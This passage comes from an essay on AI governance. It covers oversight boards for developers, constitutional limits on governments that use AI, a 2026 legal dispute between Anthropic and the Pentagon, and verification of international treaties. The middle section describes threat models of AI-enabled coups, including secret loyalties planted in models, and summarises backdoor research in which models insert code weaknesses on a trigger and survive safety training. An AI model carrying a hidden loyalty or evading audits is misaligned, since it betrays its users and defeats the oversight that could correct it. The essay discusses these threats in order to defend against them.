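A developer that accepts an outside veto may fall behind one that doesn't. Hall replies that good rules might speed up the work by reassuring researchers who fear a concentration of power. He also expects that once one company has credible oversight, others will be embarrassed to refuse it. There is little evidence of this so far. In October 2025, OpenAI accepted a committee with the power to halt releases, but a year later Frazier found nothing as explicit in Anthropic's prospectus.

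Hall's other answer is for Anthropic to promise that, once OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept an outside body with the power to halt releases, it will too. This promise might never take effect because it depends on rivals acting first, and it would not cover Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. Anthropic has no good reason to wait for other companies before adopting a rule with few drawbacks, such as giving an outside board full access to safety tests.

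Shareholders also object that they provided the money, yet an outside board could reduce the value of their investment without answering to them. This objection would be strong if a company imposed the board on existing investors, but new investors can read the rules before they buy. Anthropic warned buyers that they could not change the outcome of a shareholder vote or the election of a director "regardless of how they vote", and they still bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Weak voting rights evidently did not deter these buyers, though one sale during an AI boom does not prove that investors would accept any restriction.

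Shareholders also have less at stake than the public in the worst cases, because they can lose no more than they invested. That makes it hard to justify letting them, or the founders and staff, cancel the trust's powers during a dispute over a dangerous model. Anthropic could keep this failsafe for use against trustees who waste money or neglect their duties, but require six months' public notice before any change to the trust's powers takes effect. The trustees would then have time to act, and the public would know there was a problem.

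### When the outside body is wrong

Even a good outside board may delay more safe models than unsafe ones. Suppose that 10 of every 200 models are unsafe, and the board delays eight of those and 19 of the 190 safe ones. It has caught 80% of the unsafe models and delayed only 10% of the safe ones, yet 19 of its 27 delays, or about 70%, were unnecessary. Executives could point to that record and call the board incompetent.

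Whether the unnecessary delays are worth accepting depends on what people lose by waiting. A three-month wait for a slightly better chatbot does little harm, but people could die during a three-month wait for a model that helps to treat a disease. Board members would probably be blamed more for allowing a disaster than for postponing benefits, which would make them too cautious. They could correct for this by publishing their reasons and ending a delay as soon as they had the answers they needed from the review, even if the 90 days were not over.

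The board might also come to serve Anthropic's interests, as auditors sometimes do their clients', especially if Anthropic paid for it. Hall, who has worked on such oversight at Meta, cites Meta's Oversight Board as an example of an outside body that a contract can empower. Meta set up an independent trust to pay for the Oversight Board and accepts its rulings on individual posts, but the board can only advise on general policy. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the board could only criticise how hastily the company had announced its changes. An AI developer could easily let an outside board make final decisions on small questions and keep the large ones for itself.

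Several independent bodies could each appoint one or two members of an AI board, so that neither the company nor any single outsider controlled it. The members could serve one long term, for the reasons that apply to Anthropic's trustees. The American government would be a risky choice to appoint the rest. It has legal authority and answers to voters, but it also buys AI systems, has decided which companies may use the newest models, and has threatened developers with prosecution for slowing down. Members appointed by the White House might delay a release because the president wanted the model first.

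## Constitutional limits on governments that use advanced AI

Giving the White House seats on an AI company's board would be less risky if something reliably restrained the White House. Constitutions are supposed to restrain governments, but a ruler who breaks the constitution usually commands the police and soldiers who would have to enforce it. Some rulers obey the constitution anyway, but advanced AI could weaken their reasons to.

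### Why a ruler would obey

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. In a simple example with invented numbers, a ruler can seize property worth 3 from the farmers and give 1 of it to the merchants to keep them quiet. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If it succeeds, the farmers recover their property and the ruler loses power.

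| What happens | Ruler | Farmers | Merchants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler leaves property alone | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| The ruler seizes it and nobody resists | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| The ruler seizes it and only the farmers resist | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| The ruler seizes it and both groups resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If this happens only once, the merchants do better by staying out (9 against 7). The farmers can predict that, so they submit, and the ruler profits.

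The result can change if the ruler might try to seize the merchants' property next year. Suppose the farmers will defend the merchants later only if the merchants defend them now. The merchants would then gain 2 this year by staying out but could lose 3 in each later year. Once each group expects the other to resist, a seizure would leave the ruler with 0 instead of 2, so the ruler doesn't attempt one and nobody has to fight. The limit has become self-enforcing, which means the parties keep it because each is better off doing so, given how the others would respond to a breach.

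This works only if both groups agree on what counts as a breach. The farmers expect to gain by resisting only if they think the chance that the merchants will join them is above one in three, and merchants who regard the seizure as an ordinary tax will not join. Both groups can recognize a breach more easily if the written limit is clear, such as "The ruler may not take property without paying for it", than if it is vague, such as "the ruler shall govern justly".

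*Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) adds that a lasting constitution has to lower the stakes of politics, for powerful groups as well as ordinary citizens. People who could lose everything in an election have a reason to fight instead of handing over power. Control of a government's AI systems could raise those stakes considerably.

Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of sixteen years. Presidents have also often got around clearly written term limits, so clear wording is not enough to constrain a government.

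### Rights that an organisation can defend

In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compared the rights in constitutions around the world with what governments do. For most rights, including free speech and freedom from torture, they found little sign that putting the right in a constitution improved a government's behaviour. The main exceptions were the rights to form unions, form political parties and practise a religion, which people exercise through organisations.

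Weingast's model suggests why. A union has money and lawyers, and it can call a strike when the government attacks it, so its members don't each have to guess whether the others will resist. But the statistics are correlations, and countries with strong unions may be more likely to write union rights into their constitutions.

A right not to be watched by AI would be in the weaker group. Each person loses only a little privacy and may never find out, so the right would need an organisation with the money and legal standing to defend it.

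### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Rulers also depend on the people who carry out their orders. When right-wing rebels seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored their instructions, the central bank refused to give them money, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days.

Rulers can even want limits on their own power because they depend on supporters. In Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), an unchecked leader can recruit only limited support, because supporters expect to be cheated after the leader wins. The leader does better by organising supporters into a court that could remove the leader.

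AI could remove this dependence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that soldiers and civil servants have their own values, a duty to uphold the Constitution, and less legal protection than the president. These give them strong reasons to resist abuses. An AI system built to obey would not fear prison or have a crisis of conscience, and one system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

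Secrecy would also become easier. If a plot needs 500 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is over 99%. With only five people, it is about 5%.

In the example of the farmers and merchants, the ruler gets 0 when both groups resist because nobody is left to run the state. If AI systems could police the streets and keep the economy going, the ruler might survive united resistance and keep 3, which is more than the 2 from respecting property. The written limit would then fail even if every citizen recognised the breach and resisted.

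Human refusal has never been a dependable check, though. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him, and other officers led the troops in. An AI system that reliably refused such an order would be a better safeguard than most armies. Whether AI weakens or strengthens this check therefore depends on how governments require AI systems to behave.

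### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed version of this worry. It describes three ways AI could let a few people take over a state. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at a developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users while working for whoever planted it, and those systems might pass it on to the models they help build. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

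A small AI force loyal to one person can be enough for a coup if the rest of the army stays in its barracks, so the danger could arise well before machines replace most soldiers, which may take many years. Armies may refuse to hand their weapons to machines that obey one person, but military competition gives governments a reason to automate before they have settled whom the machines should obey.

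Anyone who built a secret loyalty into an AI model would have to hide it from colleagues, auditors and customers. The evidence on whether it would be detected is mixed. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) asked four teams to find a hidden aim that had been trained into a model. Three succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, and most customers don't either. Nobody has shown that a loyalty complex enough to support a coup could survive years of use.

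Exclusive access looks unlikely while several companies have similar models and Chinese developers catch up within months. But a lead could grow quickly if AI systems take over AI research. A government also does not need a technical lead if it can decide who may use the newest models, as the American administration has reportedly been doing since July.

Another, more general objection is that the defenders would have AI too. This objection holds only if their systems are comparable and they notice the attempt in time. A sudden coup is probably less likely than a gradual one, in which an elected government automates one agency after another for good reasons and only later finds that nobody in them can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues' precautions would help in both cases.

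### Rules for a government's AI systems

The law could require government AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers must. It is hard to decide who should tell the system what the law is. Government lawyers sometimes approve what a court would forbid, as they did with the torture of terrorism suspects in 2002, and a system that relied on their advice would have obeyed. But a system that refused too readily could fail in battle. A system could instead refuse clearly illegal orders and send doubtful ones to a judge or an independent official when there is time.

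LawAI also concedes that a system that only follows the law will exploit gaps in it. Participants in the institute's 2025 workshop discussed the risk of "perfect enforcement". Human officials sometimes refuse to carry out a lawful but cruel order, while an AI system that obeyed every law would carry it out.

**Legislative consent.** LawAI proposes that Congress ban AI from certain government work, such as criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployment, until Congress has approved the particular system. The president would submit a technical description, the test results, and a list of who may use the system and for what. Congress could demand changes and set an expiry date, then vote on the approval as an ordinary law. Testing and simpler AI tools would be approved in advance. The process resembles Senate confirmation of senior officials, which is a good comparison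 if a single system will do the work of a department.

The article's example is a system that combines purchased data, security camera footage, mortgage applications and intelligence to find crimes. It might uncover thousands of real offences, but a government could use it against opponents and ignore the crimes of its friends. The victims would find this selective enforcement hard to prove, since each might really be guilty.

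The main objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. Under a default ban, gridlock would block dangerous systems instead of letting them through, but it would also block useful ones. The proposal includes a new research office with separate majority and minority staff to give members advice they trust. One remaining weakness is that a president would have to sign the original ban, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override a veto. Another is that the penalties for breaking the ban would depend partly on prosecutors who answer to the president, who can also pardon offenders.

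**Shared control.** Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems, so that no faction has sole access. A government could also require two officials from different branches to approve any change to a military system's instructions, and buy from several developers so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's systems could not affect all the systems it uses. Shared control slows decisions, which is a bigger problem in missile defence than in choosing whom to investigate. It also fails if one person can dismiss everyone who shares control.

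**Independent logs.** A record of every instruction to an AI system would let courts and legislators find out later who ordered what. The executive should not be able to edit the record or choose its keeper. A court or a congressional office would be a safer keeper than an inspector general, whom the president can dismiss. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in his first week back in office in January 2025. Spies would want the log, so its keeper would need strong security and strict access rules.

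### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 tested how far a developer can limit a government's use of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department began demanding in autumn 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses".

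On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that if it did not agree within three days, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with it. The formal designation followed in early March.

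Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, an under secretary, feared that the company might alter or disable Claude during a war. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

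The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's decision.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
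| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

The different definitions explain much of the disagreement. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about the department's motives, and the California court had better evidence on that question. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision that Anthropic was a security risk, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here", referring to their contract talks. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. People who feared sabotage would have been unlikely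 to do either.

The arguments about the risk of manipulation are more evenly balanced. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the department has it, and the department tests each new model before using it. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. This concern is reasonable because hidden loyalties are hard to detect, but it applies to every developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only difference between the company and other developers.

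In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would now face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. The merchants in Weingast's model are in the same position. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic, but some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Civil liberties groups and 149 former judges did too, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Chilton and Versteeg's findings suggest that organisations like these would mount a better defence than scattered citizens.

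Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by that month. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts.

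### Who should set the limits

There is a good democratic argument against letting a company decide how an army may fight. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and another chief executive might impose limits that most people would find absurd. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over the technology's lawful military uses.

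The weakness of "all lawful uses" is that the executive has a large say in what is lawful. American agencies can buy some personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department can rewrite, just as a developer can rewrite its own safety framework.

Anthropic's limits were weak too. They existed only in a contract, and the company could not see how the department used Claude or block forbidden uses. When the department disliked the terms, it turned to other suppliers. A developer's refusal can draw attention to a danger, but it does not stop the government from using another company's product.

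The decisions should therefore be separate. Developers know best what their models can do reliably, and should be free to refuse a sale. The department should be free to buy elsewhere, but should not punish developers for refusing. Congress should decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, because only a law would still bind the department after it changed suppliers. Congress has not done so, and the question was instead settled in a contract negotiation.

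### Overseers who cannot follow the system

All these rules assume that legislators, judges and officials can understand what they oversee. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always taken this for granted. Citizens need to follow a government's reasons to judge them, and to recognise an abuse before they can challenge it. Rost applies six tests, including accountability and the ability to correct mistakes, to an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate, and finds structural failures on four. Better institutional design might fix two of these, including the failure to keep the authority within its mandate. The other two would remain, because people could not follow its reasons or effectively contest its power. Checks that normally back one another up would also weaken together, because they all depend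 on human understanding.

Overseers don't need to match the expertise of those they oversee. Legislators supervise central banks without the expertise to set interest rates themselves, because they can follow the banks' explanations, look at the results and change the law. LawAI adds that judging claims about a particular system is easier than writing rules for every possible one. These points answer Rost's argument better when it is applied to present systems than to the superintelligent authority Rost has in mind.

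The Anthropic case shows a milder version of the problem. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the technology's unpredictability helped justify the department's decision. If courts defer to the executive because they cannot understand a system, the executive gains power as its systems become harder to understand.

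A government AI system can make too many decisions for inspectors to review, even when each one is easy to follow. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and an inspector checks a random 1,000. The inspector will almost certainly find abuse if 1% of the decisions are abusive, but has about a 90% chance of finding none if the government targets only 100 opponents a day. A second AI system could search the whole log. It should come from a different developer and be overseen by Congress or a court, so that it is less likely to have the same faults or serve the same interests as the first. People who suspect they are targets should also be able to ask a judge to search the log for their names.

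## Agreements between states

Courts and legislatures can sometimes restrain their own government's use of AI, but they have no power over a foreign government. No world authority can fine the United States or China for breaking a treaty. An agreement between them therefore has to be self-enforcing, like the limits on rulers in Weingast's model.

### How soon a state must catch a cheat

Suppose two states repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. In each period, a state gets *R* if both are cautious, *T* if it races while the other is cautious, and *P* if both race. Each promises to be cautious until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then to race forever. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

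Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with the present one. If the other state takes *k* periods to discover the cheating, the cheat gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on. The totals are:

- for keeping the agreement, *R*/(1 − *δ*)
- for cheating, [*T*(1 − *δ*ᵏ) + *Pδ*ᵏ]/(1 − *δ*)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when *R* ≥ *T* − *δ*ᵏ(*T* − *P*), which gives the condition

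*δ*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so *δ* must be at least 0.5 if cheating is detected after one period, about 0.71 after two and about 0.84 after four. In the trust game, where racing alone yields only 2, the right-hand side is negative and any *δ* satisfies the condition.

Rapid progress in AI makes the condition harder to meet, partly because *δ* depends on how likely the game is to continue. Suppose each period lasts three months, and in each there is a 20% chance that one state will gain a lead so large that neither state's later actions matter. Then *δ* cannot be above 0.8, and the agreement holds only if cheating is detected within nine months. If the chance is 40%, the limit for detection is three months.

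A state that cheats may also keep the lead it gained before it was caught. If that lead raises its payoff in the later race from 1 to 2, *δ*ᵏ must be at least 0.67. If the lead raises the payoff to 3 or more, no agreement can hold, because the state loses nothing by being caught. Inspectors who always take six months to detect cheating therefore offer less protection as AI development speeds up.

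Fear of a race can help sustain an agreement. If both governments expected a race to leave them with −3 instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. But the promise to race forever also makes false alarms dangerous, since a state that mistook weather-forecasting computations for a secret training run would start a race that neither side wanted. A treaty can require consultations first so that an honest state has time to explain, though this also gives a dishonest state more time to cheat.

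### Inspections that reveal too much

Closer inspections could shorten the delay in detecting cheating, but states may fear the inspections more than the cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to prove compliance, but not so much that rivals learn how to defeat that state.

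The condition above can account for secrets lost to inspections. Suppose each state loses secrets worth 1 per period while the agreement lasts. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 2/(5 − 1 − 1), or 0.67. For states with a *δ* of 0.9, the inspectors then have three periods to detect cheating instead of six. If the lost secrets are worth 2 per period, both states do as well in an open race as under the agreement, and faster inspections cannot sustain it.

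Coe and Vaynman include Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War among their cases. American intelligence agencies used the United Nations inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, so Iraq had some reason to fear inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this risk in 1972 by limiting missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. They did not limit the number of warheads, and both then put several warheads on each missile.

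In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is used throughout a country's armed forces and economy, a close look exposes more secrets. AI has both problems. The same data centre can run a chatbot and plan air strikes, and an inspector who could tell the difference might also learn how the strikes work.

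Engineers can limit what inspectors see. In the 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on instruments to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. A similar device in a data centre might report how much computing went into training while hiding the model. Both governments would have to trust the device, though each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

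### Nuclear safeguards and the Montreal Protocol

Two older agreements show that an agreement's success depends heavily on what inspectors look for and what a country could gain by cheating. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they comply. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

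| | Nuclear safeguards | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What others monitor | Uranium and plutonium, through inspections, cameras and seals | National reports on production and trade, plus the air itself |
| Time to detect a breach | The IAEA aims for between a month and a year | About six years in the best-known case |
| What a cheat gains | Possibly a bomb | A cheaper chemical |
| What a breach costs | Referral to the UN Security Council, sanctions, sometimes war | Loss of trade and aid, though members usually offer help first |

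The IAEA bases its targets for detecting missing nuclear material on how long a state would need to turn that material into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment. AI inspectors would need a similar estimate of how soon a hidden data centre could train a dangerous model.

Nuclear safeguards have failed both to detect violations and to stop them after detection. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors checked the material it had declared, and governments later agreed on wider powers for the IAEA. In North Korea, inspectors' samples showed in 1992 that the country had probably produced more plutonium than it admitted, but it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions hurt North Korea but evidently hurt its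 rulers less than giving up the bomb would have. Still, there are nine nuclear powers today, fewer than the 15 or 20 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 there could be by 1975. This is partly because of alliances and the difficulty of building a bomb.

The Montreal Protocol had an easier task. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricted, and substitutes soon became available. Members had to stop trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early signatories did not have to act alone. Every UN member eventually joined.

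In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Six years of cheating did limited harm because the ozone layer changes slowly, and measuring the air exposed nobody's secrets.

States would be strongly tempted to break an AI agreement, as they are with nuclear agreements, but the supply chain is more like that of CFCs because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. However, instruments cannot detect a trained model in the air as they can CFCs, and a thief can copy a model, which is impossible with plutonium.

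The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempts five established nuclear powers from its ban, but an AI treaty would be pointless if it exempted the countries leading in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) therefore treats START, the American-Soviet arms reduction treaty of 1991, as perhaps the closest precedent. START required detailed inspections, had a 15-year term, and allowed a country to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. The United States and Russia extended its successor, New START, for five years shortly before it would have expired, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of violations. The extension ran out in February 2026.

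Withdrawal clauses with a notice period make agreement easier, because no government will bind itself forever on a technology it can't predict. A state that announces its withdrawal gives up most of the head start that makes cheating attractive. The notice period would have to be long enough for the other side to prepare, and the treaty should stop the departing state from stockpiling chips during it.

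### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards, and each would license and supervise its own developers. The organisation would verify that a country's laws meet the standards and that its regulators enforce them.

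Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues borrow from the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The money laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force, publishes a list of countries with weak controls but cannot fine them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after the task force listed it.

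Inspecting a regulator reveals far less than inspecting a model, so the proposal largely avoids Coe and Vaynman's dilemma. Enforcing it looks harder. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country used AI to design a toy. Losing a certificate would seriously harm a small country, but a certifier that failed the United States or China would be asking every other member to give up much of its trade. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

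### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the text of a much stricter treaty, which the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 20 times as many, so companies could not train new frontier models, but people could keep using existing ones.

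Inspectors would verify where advanced chips are and what they are being used for. Owners of more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored data centres. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

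If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would need roughly five years to reach the training limit. A hidden cluster of 160 chips would need about six months, and one of 1,000 about a month. Inspectors could therefore miss a few small clusters without much danger, but would have to find a large one quickly.

Those times will shrink as researchers learn to get the same ability from fewer calculations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists such progress among the main threats to verification, along with distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites. It argues that several imperfect methods can still work together. If chip sales records, satellite images of power use and informants each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden data centre within a year, the chance of at least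 one exposing it would be about 88%.

The research ban would be harder to verify than the limits on chips, because a few people with a good idea don't need a large data centre. Inspectors could interview scientists and protect informants, but the ban would also need much more intrusive surveillance, which a government could abuse to watch its critics. The draft describes its numbers as guesses that need further study. It would leave many inspection details to later agreements, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left them to each country and the IAEA.

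### Diplomacy in December 2026

Governments are far from agreeing to such a treaty. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the call does not provide for fines.

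Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He also wanted governments to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The next day, he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

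Guterres can't make any country take part, and the United States and China can each veto action in the Security Council. Participants at the Barbados summit wanted shared regional pools of chips to give poorer countries basic access to computing power. Rich countries could offer this access in return for monitoring, much as the ozone fund paid poorer countries to give up CFCs.

The United States and China matter most because their companies build nearly all the leading models. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement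 in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) called it AI.

Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

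Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the promise is almost impossible to verify, because neither country can see whether an officer on the other side weighed a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

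The incident channel could prevent a false alarm from ending a future agreement. It does little to shorten *k*, since a cheating state would not report itself. Exchanging test methods could help more, by giving the two governments a common way to tell whether a model had exceeded a limit.

In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The restrictions may slow China down and give Washington something to bargain with. They also encourage China to make its own chips, which would be harder for outsiders to count. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy while it tried to develop its own. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

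### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Sceptics expect no stronger agreement until something goes badly wrong. Before a crisis, governments are certain of what they would give up by accepting restraint, while the benefits are still disputed. Sceptics can point to earlier agreements that followed crises. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

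Some sceptics doubt that even a crisis would help. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, while the United States wants to preserve it. But the Soviet Union also opposed that order, yet signed several arms treaties. To reach an agreement, two rivals need only prefer joint caution to a joint race. A War on the Rocks analysis of a broader range of agreements found that arms control is possible in tense times as well as calm ones.

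The objection that the two governments don't yet want a deal is harder to answer. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement in principle before verification matters, and that each will weigh the shared benefits against its wish for the best position. A country that is ahead would like to freeze the race, but its rival would like to catch up first. Bessent thinks American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which leaves little room for a limit that China would accept. Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026) reports that the White House also accused groups based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

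Some agreements came before any disaster. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases on the continent and let members inspect one another's stations, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there. In both cases, governments gave up things they did not yet badly want, whereas they already badly want advanced AI. The Montreal Protocol is a mixed case because governments signed it in 1987, two years after scientists announced the ozone hole but before they had settled what caused it.

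A crisis might also come too late, if it was irreversible or left one state far ahead. Even a smaller crisis could speed up the race if each government blamed the other or decided that only a stronger AI of its own would protect it. People who expect a crisis to make governments negotiate should therefore want the inspection methods ready before it happens. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that good verification could help bring about an agreement, because governments are more willing to discuss limits they know they can check.

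Governments could act within months of Chernobyl partly because the IAEA had existed since 1957. A register of advanced chips would take longer to build if it began after an accident, because inspectors would first have to find the chips that companies had been selling for years.
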